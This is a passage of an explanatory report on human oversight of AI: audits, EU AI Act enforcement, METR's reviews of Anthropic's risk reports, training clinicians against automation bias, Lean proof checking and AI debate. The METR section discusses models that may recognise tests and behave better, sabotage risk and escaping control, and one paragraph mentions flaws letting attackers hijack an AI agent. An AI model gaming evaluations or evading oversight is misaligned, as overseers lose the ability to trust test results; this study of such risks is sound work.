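The state auditors in New York did well with ordinary audit methods, and public auditors elsewhere have examined systems more closely. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies and found that only three met all its basic requirements. The police, for instance, had not checked their crime-forecasting system for bias. Other weaknesses, such as poor control over who could access a system, would have been familiar to any auditor of computer systems.

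In the Institute of Internal Auditors' worldwide *Risk in Focus* survey for 2026, nearly half of the heads of internal audit who replied put digital disruption, including AI, among their organisation's five biggest risks. ISACA, a professional body for information systems auditors, found in 2025 that almost nine in ten of the professionals it polled expected to need AI training within two years, though it sells such training and so has an interest in the result. Neither survey tested whether auditors could find a fault in an AI system.

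In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors in the United Kingdom, reported on how the six largest accounting firms supervise their own automated tools. The firms had procedures for approving tools before use, but they didn't formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality. A firm that doesn't measure the effects of its own software may struggle to advise a client on how to do so.

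*Man Versus Machine* (2022), an experiment by Benjamin Commerford and colleagues, came closer to measuring competence at oversight. Auditors reviewed a client's estimate and received evidence that it was wrong, either from a human specialist at their firm or from the firm's AI system. Those who received it from the AI proposed smaller corrections. Unlike the radiologists in the mammography experiments, who trusted AI too much, these auditors gave it too little weight, perhaps because they would have to defend the correction to a client who disagreed.

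Auditors who use AI also need to check their own work. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte gave the Australian government a review of an automated system that penalises people on welfare benefits. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, knew the literature well enough to notice that the review cited publications that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte admitted using a generative AI model and refunded part of its fee of about A$440,000.

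### What the AI Act expects of its authorities

European regulators have far stronger inspection powers than New York's. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, the authorities that supervise high-risk systems can demand the provider's documentation and the data used to train and test the system. They can also obtain the source code if they need it to assess compliance and other methods have proved insufficient. An authority looking into the triage tool could therefore inspect it at every level, from the specification to the training data.

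Authorities need staff with varied expertise to use those rights. Article 70 requires each member state's authorities to have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data and computing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and laws. Hardly anyone knows all of these subjects well, so even a small country needs a team.

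Member states had to name their authorities by August 2025, but by Marcelin's count most still had no official contact point in March 2026. Having a contact point is little evidence that an authority could inspect a system, since a ministry can set one up before it hires any engineers. Spain created a new agency for AI, while Germany's government gave the main role to the regulator for telecommunications and energy. An existing regulator has experience with inspections and fines but has to find people who understand AI, whereas a new agency has to acquire both the experience and the people.

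The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information from their developers, test the models itself, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, policy officers and administrators. If each of the 27 member states hired five people able to test a model, the EU would need 135 of them, more than the 125 in the Commission's figure for the whole office.

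Regulators can share experts instead of each hiring their own. The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, which the Commission's rules limit to 60 members. The panel advises the AI Office on how to evaluate models and can send it a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a serious risk across the EU. National authorities can also call on the experts, though they may have to pay. This suits a small country that needs a specialist only a few times a year. But the panel can't order a company to do anything, and its members must be independent of AI developers, which excludes many of the people who know the newest models best.

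### Can governments afford the experts?

To hire people who can inspect AI systems, public bodies must compete with some of the best-paying employers in the world. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. US federal staff on the standard pay scale could earn at most $195,200 that year. This comparison overstates the gap for some jobs, because a few very large awards raise the average and shares can lose value, but no plausible adjustment would close it.

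The United Kingdom has partly exempted its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, from normal civil-service pay. In 2025 the institute advertised its most senior technical posts at £145,000, of which £68,770 was basic salary and £76,230 was a "technical talent allowance". Even with the allowance, the total was about $190,000, slightly less than the ordinary ceiling on American civil-service pay.

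That was enough to build a strong team. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some researchers accept lower pay because they believe in the work or want to test models before release. The rest of the British government has found hiring harder. In March 2025 a parliamentary committee reported that about half of the digital and data posts the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled. Each exemption may also draw specialists away from other public bodies, such as a medical regulator that has to approve triage tools but pays ordinary salaries.

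The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Congress allotted it up to $10 million for 2024. If each employee cost $250,000 with overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The centre has no general power to demand access to a model, so it depends on agreements with AI companies.

Even a small team can find serious faults when a developer cooperates. In 2025 the centre's staff found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. An attacker who combined them could take control of the agent about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Higher pay for inspectors would probably lead to more discoveries like this, because security testers can clearly tell whether an attack works.

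### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Inspectors have no clear measure of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. METR, the evaluation group that measures time horizons, has some of the most experienced people in this field, so its reviews of Anthropic show what remains difficult even for skilled inspectors.

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. One of the argument's eight claims is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere without the company having noticed. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and its alignment test results.

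Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

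Limited access explains part of that doubt. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, so they couldn't test the models or check the raw data. Even so, the internal version changed their assessment, because it included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one and that made the company's monitoring look weaker. An equally skilled reader with only the public version would have been too reassured. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, though it did neither.

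More access would not have removed all the doubt, because the tests may be unreliable. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and agreed that the risk was very low. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were. A model may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave better as a result. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

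Evaluation awareness is especially troublesome because it can defeat several tests at once. Suppose each of two tests misses a dangerous model 30% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both will miss it only 9% of the time. But if both fail because the model recognises tests, both will still miss it 30% of the time. An auditor with two clean results can't tell which case applies without knowing why each test might fail.

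The March and October reviews both relied heavily on reasons that may not apply to the next model. METR said it would have been less confident in March if Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A record of safe use is reasonable evidence, but an unreleased model doesn't have one. Limited capability reassured the reviewers in October, but that argument will weaken as models improve.

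METR had much better access when it assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, and it found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, did the work of about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, all without payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Yet different reasonable analyses of the benchmark scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. The estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from other developers, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its competitors tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

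After eleven weeks inside the company, the evaluators still could not rule out either "hardly faster" or "almost three times as fast". The difference matters because Anthropic has set a threshold for automated research that is meant to give early warning of danger. In a companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold. A company and a well-informed inspector can thus disagree about whether a warning threshold has been crossed, even when they have much the same evidence.

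Outsiders have little chance of settling the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers can see METR's conclusions and a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but they have to trust its judgment on much of the rest.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this kind of trust isn't good enough yet. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims about the risk are mostly too vague to verify. A model may also do well on an alignment benchmark because its training taught it to do well on benchmarks. Cotra wants outside evaluators to work more like scientists, testing many hypotheses and publishing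 as much of the evidence as they can. Other researchers could then judge the evaluators too, and a company would gain less by hiring a friendly evaluator.

A financial auditor can rely on accounting standards that took decades to develop, while METR has had to invent many of its methods as it goes. Publishing more evidence would help improve those methods, but Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The company has a commercial reason to say so, but it may be right, and faster competitors would leave inspectors even less time to learn how to test the next model.

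## Does AI training make people better overseers?

Few hospitals, courts or ministries could hire evaluators like METR's, so most train the staff they already have. The EU has legally required this training since February 2025. In the US, court administrators had not offered AI training to nearly half of the federal judges surveyed that December. Few experiments have tested whether such training helps people catch an AI system's mistakes, and their results are mixed.

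### What Article 4 requires

Article 4 of the AI Act applies to every provider and deployer of AI systems, from triage tools to office chatbots. The original text, quoted in Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025), required them to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and anyone else who operates AI for them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping that duty and instead having the Commission and member states encourage AI literacy.

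The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) kept the duty on employers but weakened it. Employers must take measures to "support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee any specific level of it in any individual. The Commission must now publish practical examples of compliance, and a board of member states' representatives must recommend common objectives.

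Legislators said in the preamble that strict duties didn't suit every kind of company and burdened small ones. They also called AI literacy a strategic priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions". The second point is an odd reason to weaken an obligation, since a company that already treated literacy as a priority could have complied easily.

The practical difference may be small, because the old duty also required only best efforts. But "a sufficient level" was a result that a regulator could have tried to measure. A hospital that shows every nurse a one-hour video can now argue more easily that it has done enough, although the article still requires employers to consider what their staff already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect.

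The *AI literacy* guidance from Germany's AI regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, states that employers need no standardised course, outside certificate or AI officer. It recommends refresher training, regular evaluation and good records, because a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care if someone is harmed. Its suggested curriculum covers the terms and history of AI, then the technology and legal classification of the systems in use, then training for particular roles, but an employer could teach all of it without asking staff to find an error.

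The Digital Omnibus did not change Article 26, so from December 2027 the hospital will still have to choose competent people to oversee its triage tool, but Article 4 does not specify which training would make them competent.

### Three trials in Lahore

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at the Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan, and colleagues have run two randomised trials of physicians who used chatbots to diagnose written cases. One varied access to the chatbot, and the other varied the quality of its advice.

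| What the trial varied | Physicians | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the chatbot | 58 | GPT-4o | 27.5 points higher with access |
| Errors planted in its advice | 44 | GPT-4o | 14.0 points lower with errors |

The points are percentage points on a diagnostic reasoning score. *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), the access trial's registration, describes the scoring. For each case, a physician names three possible diagnoses, lists the findings for and against each, picks the most likely one and proposes up to three next steps. The final diagnosis earns up to two points and the next steps up to six, so a physician can get the diagnosis wrong and still score fairly well.

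All the physicians in the access trial had taken a course on AI that included how to recognise its mistakes. The course lasted 20 hours, according to the university LUMS's own account of the study. The physicians then had 75 minutes to complete up to six cases. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that those with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

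Both groups in Lahore had taken the course, so the trial measured the benefit of access to the chatbot, not of training. Goh and colleagues had found almost no benefit when they gave GPT-4 to American physicians without training them, but the course may not explain the difference, because the Lahore physicians also had far more room to improve. The American physicians had a median score of 74% without AI, slightly above the Lahore physicians' average with it, though different graders marked the two trials.

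GPT-4o alone beat the physicians who were using it by 11.5 points. The physicians did better than the AI in 31% of cases, which Qazi says involved warning signs and details of the patient's situation that the AI seemed to have missed. A trained physician can therefore add something to a stronger model. On average, though, the physicians in this trial lost more by not using the model's good advice than they added with their own judgment.

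*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what chatbots can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician received six cases and could consult or ignore GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify* (2025), the cases came in random order, so the physicians could not tell from the sequence which recommendations contained errors.

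Physicians who received the unaltered advice scored 84.9%, and those who received advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The score for the final diagnosis alone was 18.3 points lower with the errors, so they affected more than the written reasoning.

These averages understate the damage, because half of the advice in the group with planted errors was sound. If those physicians did as well as the others on the three sound cases, their score on the three flawed ones was

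2 × 73.3 − 84.9 ≈ 62%

or 23 points lower. Some of them never saw the errors, either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* puts the share of participants who consulted ChatGPT at about 70%. If the other 30% lost nothing, those who looked lost about 33 points on the flawed cases.

Physicians were vulnerable to bad advice even after a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation. The trial had no untrained group, as Sánchez also notes, so it doesn't show that the course was useless. The first row below gives the trial's rounded results. The other rows are invented, but each is compatible with what the researchers found.

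| | Score with sound advice | Score with planted errors | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained physicians in Lahore | 85% | 73% | 12 |
| Untrained, if training helps a lot | 80% | 55% | 25 |
| Untrained, if training changes nothing | 85% | 73% | 12 |
| Untrained, if training backfires | 80% | 75% | 5 |

Training could backfire if it made physicians comfortable enough with a chatbot to consult it more often. A comparison group of another 44 physicians without training would have shown which row is closest to the truth. Employers who pay for AI courses have good reason to fund that trial. Training 200 clinicians for 20 hours each takes 4,000 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person.

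A third trial at the university, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tests two aids for physicians working with ChatGPT-5.1, a cue about the model's baseline accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. In March 2026 the university was still recruiting and wanted 50 physicians. Because the trial presents the cue and the signal together, it can't easily separate their effects. An employer could use such warnings alongside a course, since people see them as they read the advice.

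### Experiments with an untrained group

Psychologists who study cockpits and control rooms have made the comparison missing from Lahore. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000) gave people a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Some participants were first trained about automation bias. The training made them less likely to follow a wrong instruction that other instruments contradicted (a commission error), but it didn't reduce omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid didn't report it.

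A warning about automation bias might help a clinician who reads a triage score that is too low, because the score is a wrong instruction. It might not have helped the mammogram readers in Nottingham, who made omission errors when they passed over cancers that the software hadn't marked.

Omission errors can also go unnoticed across a whole health system. Sánchez describes a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone independently evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Nurses could learn from experience that most alerts were false, but not how many patients had developed sepsis without an alert. A better AI course wouldn't have given them a way to find out.

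Practice with failures seems to prepare overseers better than a warning does. In a 2008 experiment, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey taught 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some participants experienced failures of the aid during training, while others were only told that it could fail. The first group checked the aid's later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. The sample was small, but the result makes sense, since people who have seen an aid fail have a reason to check its advice and know what to look for.

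A more recent experiment tested short tutorials on machine learning. *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance on Machine Learning Models* (Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin, 2022) found that an interactive tutorial about the specific model reduced overreliance among people who were already good at the task, but made no difference to people who were bad at it. If the same holds in hospitals, an AI course could help an experienced emergency physician use what they know about beta-blockers, but would do little for someone who lacks that knowledge.

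All three experiments used simplified tasks, and none followed people for months afterwards. They are still better evidence about training than the Lahore trials because they compared trained and untrained people. They suggest training can reduce some errors when it is specific and includes practice.

### AI literacy, trust and self-assessment

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel, 2025) found that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it, even though they thought it less capable and less ethical. The researchers tested people's knowledge of AI and found this pattern both in comparisons between countries and in six further studies. Most of the people they surveyed had predicted that those who knew more would be more willing to use AI.

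Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic. Someone who doesn't know how a chatbot works is more likely to feel awe when it writes a poem. The pattern weakened or reversed for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, such as analysing test results. A course that reduces that awe might therefore make staff more cautious about a chatbot's sympathetic advice and more willing to use a dull but accurate scoring tool. Both changes would often be improvements. But willingness to use AI isn't the same as belief in its answers, and the study didn't measure whether people who knew more about AI caught more errors.

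Knowing about AI may also make people worse at judging their own work. In *AI Makes You Smarter But None the Wiser* (2025), Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use ChatGPT to answer 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test. Participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population that had worked without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four points. Those who rated their technical knowledge of AI highly were more confident and less accurate in judging how they had done. A second study with 452 people had similar results.

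The two papers' findings are compatible, because a person can feel less awe at AI and still be too sure of the answers they produce with it. Tully and colleagues measured literacy with a test that had right and wrong answers, while Fernandes and colleagues asked people to rate themselves, so some of the "literate" participants in the logic study may just have been confident. Neither team trained anyone, and people who choose to learn about AI may differ from those an employer sends on a course.

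Medical students also had trouble judging AI's effect on them after a lecture on what it can and can't do. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, asked 185 second-year students to rank possible diagnoses for a case, use a chatbot and then rank them again. Sixty-five students improved and 26 got worse. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, so the students could tell that it had changed their minds but not whether the change was an improvement. Like the clinicians in the knee experiment who denied that the AI had misled them, they needed someone else to show them their mistakes.

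This is a reason to end an AI course by marking people's work rather than with a satisfaction survey, which would only have recorded how useful the 65 and the 26 thought the chatbot was.

### What training should contain

Many people recommend that clinicians form their own view before they see the AI's. Sánchez includes this in "calibrated reliance", in which clinicians start with their own hypotheses, treat the AI's output as one piece of evidence and investigate any disagreement. Sánchez presents this approach as a proposal, not a tested method.

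Experiments outside medicine give it some support. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested three ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's advice, including having them decide first. Together, these methods reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's answers did. People least liked the designs that worked best, so staff may find ways around the extra step unless someone explains the reason for it.

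Research on diagnosis points partly the other way. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites evidence that suggestions help physicians most before they have formed a hypothesis, and hardly at all afterwards. In a 2015 trial with British family doctors, Olga Kostopoulou and colleagues found that an early list of possible diagnoses raised accuracy by about six percentage points, while a later list made almost no difference. Doctors who have already settled on an explanation may dismiss good suggestions as easily as bad ones.

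The order of the two opinions mattered less in the trial by Everett and colleagues, where the AI described how its opinion differed from the clinician's. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that chance could explain.

Whether a person should see the AI's answer before or after forming their own depends on their task. A doctor who wants ideas about a puzzling patient should probably see the AI's list early. A clinician whose job is to catch the triage tool's mistakes should write down an urgency score before seeing the tool's, because a person who starts from the machine's answer has little to compare it with. This takes a few seconds and leaves a record of every disagreement. It won't prevent all errors, since all of Hayden's students ranked their diagnoses before using the chatbot and 26 still got worse. It also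 works only while the person can do the task unaided, which is another reason to worry about deskilling.

Some other training content should stay useful for decades because it concerns people or how information reaches a system. Staff can learn to ask which facts the tool never receives, to check its claims against a source that the AI didn't produce, and to look at the places it hasn't marked. They can also learn to give a reason for accepting advice other than that the system produced it, as the medical ethicist Daniel Sokol recommends in an article that Sánchez cites. These habits apply to human advice too. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by about the same amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

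Prompting techniques go out of date much sooner. In the radiology study on medical explanations, asking the model to reason step by step made its answers five percentage points more accurate than a plain prompt did. That was worth teaching at the time, but many newer models reason this way without being asked. Outdated lists of things AI can't do are worse than useless, because they lead overseers to relax about abilities that a new model has acquired. Tips on spotting AI-generated images by their odd hands or blurred text have the same problem.

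A hospital could teach the lasting habits thoroughly once, have staff practise them regularly, and cover the details that change between versions in a short briefing whenever it installs a new one. Most of the practice should use real cases from the staff's own work. Some should contain planted errors, and others should be cases where the AI was right but the clinician is likely to doubt it, because staff who practise only on errors could learn to overrule everything. Each person should estimate their score before seeing it, since people who use AI tend to overestimate how well they have done. For the triage tool, the cases should include at least one patient whose pulse is normal only because of a beta-blocker, and an urgent patient whom the tool scored correctly for a reason that isn't obvious at the bedside.

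## What can a non-expert check with technical help?

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. To find the factors of 8,051 by hand, a person may have to try dividing it by 23 prime numbers, from 2 up to 83. Confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, whether a person or an AI system found the factors. The difference grows with the size of the number. In 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit number, a computation that would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. A laptop can check their answer in a fraction of a second.

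A person can therefore supervise a far more capable AI system on any question whose answer they can check quickly and reliably. The most impressive examples are in mathematics.

### What a proof checker guarantees

A formal proof sets out every step in enough detail for a computer to check it against the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians mostly use a program called Lean for this, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Lean's small core, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or theorems already in place, and it rejects the whole proof if even one step among millions fails.

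Formal proofs used to be rare because people had to write them by hand. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days.

Two months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. He released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). An attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change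 Everything*).

Mathematicians nevertheless certified the proof within a day, far too quickly for anyone to have read it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they had to confirm:

- the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis correctly;
- the code compiles;
- the code proves that statement and not a similar one;
- the proof is valid.

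Computers did nearly all the work on the last three. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools compared the theorem it proved with the official statement. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. People used more than one because a checker can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, once AI models had become good at finding them. A false proof would have to get past every checker, which is unlikely unless they share a flaw. Breitner's own checker also comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound.

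The first item on the list still needs a person who understands both Lean and the mathematics. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about Lean. By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard's two-line Lean version looks right and compiles without an error, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

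Nobody could prove that false version, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A statement that is true but too weak is more likely to mislead people, because it can have a valid proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to settle a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is a lesser result from the same paper. A reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that Lean had checked the claim about the conjecture.

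Some statements are also too long to check quickly. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case, because its statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts had vetted it. A recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully.

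A formal proof about the triage tool could also leave out an important factor. Engineers could prove that a faster pulse never makes a patient's score less urgent, and the proof would be valid even though the tool ignores beta-blockers.

### Why a conference asks authors for a video

AI can now produce correct results that their authors don't understand. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 partly for this reason. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes a concern that authors who generate papers with AI might be unable to answer basic questions about them, so each submission must include a video in which an author explains the work.

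Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes and show at least one listed author. Authors may use AI to prepare their slides, but a person has to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

The rule tests the authors' understanding, which a proof checker can't do, but not whether the theorem is true. Judges in Ontario use a similar method when they press lawyers to explain arguments that AI helped write. Unlike a judge, though, a reviewer watching a recording can't ask follow-up questions. Watching every video once, at 25 minutes each, would also take about 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. The conference's public list shows 1,665 submissions, more than the 1,200 to 1,600 that STOC had thought reasonable to expect. The committee calls the new rules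 experiments and plans to adjust them.

### How debate works

Most questions that overseers face have no quick check. No calculation can confirm that a patient needed urgent care or that a new model is safe to release. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed debate as a method for such questions. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. A debate about the triage tool might go like this:

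1. The judge asks whether the tool is safe for patients who take common heart drugs.
2. The first AI system argues that it is, because the tool under-rated only one patient in 200 last year.
3. The second replies that all 300 of those patients were among the 6,000 who take beta-blockers, so the rate for that group was one in 20.
4. The first answers that patients on beta-blockers are older, and that age explains the difference.
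5. The second points to the hospital's figures for patients of the same age who don't take the drugs. The tool rated them correctly.
6. The judge looks up those figures and picks a winner.

The judge had to check only the one point the argument came to depend on, without having to think of beta-blockers or analyse 60,000 visits. Courts rely on something similar when each side calls an expert to find flaws in the other's evidence. Developers can also use debate in training by rewarding whichever system wins. They hope lies are harder to defend than to expose, so that honest arguments win more often.

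Debate could greatly reduce the number of claims a judge has to check. If a claim rests on ten smaller claims, each of those on ten more, and so on for six levels, there are a million claims at the bottom. Checking them all would take years. In a debate, the opponent picks one claim to dispute at each level, so the judge follows six choices and checks a single claim at the end.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) reviews the theory behind this. With a long enough debate, a judge who can solve only quick problems could settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems with a modest amount of memory if given unlimited time, but most computer scientists believe that such a judge could not solve many of them alone. The theory assumes that the debaters can find the best arguments and that the judge never makes a mistake, so experiments with real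 judges matter.

### Do human judges reach the right answer?

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues, reported an early success. Judges answered questions about a story that only the AI debaters could read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), using weaker AI models as judges. Debate usually worked better than a single AI adviser arguing for an assigned answer. But it clearly beat a judge working alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Part of the benefit in Khan's experiment may therefore have come from debaters supplying useful quotations, which wouldn't help an official who already has all the documents.

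Two newer experiments tested people on questions they already had opinions about. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people, half with mainstream views and half sceptics, to judge factual claims about Covid-19. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, and the judge could question either one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known technologies. Both experiments also included sessions with a single AI adviser, which was assigned the right answer about half the time.

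| Questions | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 claims | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Little-known technologies | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both cases, but 57.6% isn't much better than the 50% a person would get by guessing. The debate group in that experiment also started ten points below the other group, which left it more room to improve.

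The single adviser looks useless in the table because its good and bad effects cancel out. Splitting the Covid results by whether the adviser was right gives a different picture. Judges' accuracy rose from about 62% to 84% with a correct adviser and fell from about 61% to 37% with a wrong one. If *q* is the share of cases in which the adviser is right, and people react to it in the same way, the adviser does as well as debate when

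*q* × 84% + (1 − *q*) × 37% = 70%

or when *q* is about 0.70. A person would then do better with one adviser that is right 90% of the time than with a debate. Debate is more attractive when the adviser is often wrong or has a reason to mislead, and the person relying on it may not know whether either is true.

Groups of judges did better than individuals. When Carro and colleagues combined judges' votes and gave more weight to the confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the case after the debate did not improve accuracy further. A committee that uses debate might therefore benefit from recording each member's vote before members discuss the case.

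Style can also sway judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about detective stories with known culprits. Changing how one side argued, without changing the evidence in the story, moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only debates in which the change swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect in ordinary debates may be smaller.

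### When an AI system judges the debate

People are too slow to judge all the answers an AI model gives in training, so researchers also test weaker AI models as judges, with mixed results. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation of why a critic helps in some cases but not others. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a copy of it acted as a critic, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two,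 the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to repeat its objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing after the first critique, so the method could require little computation.

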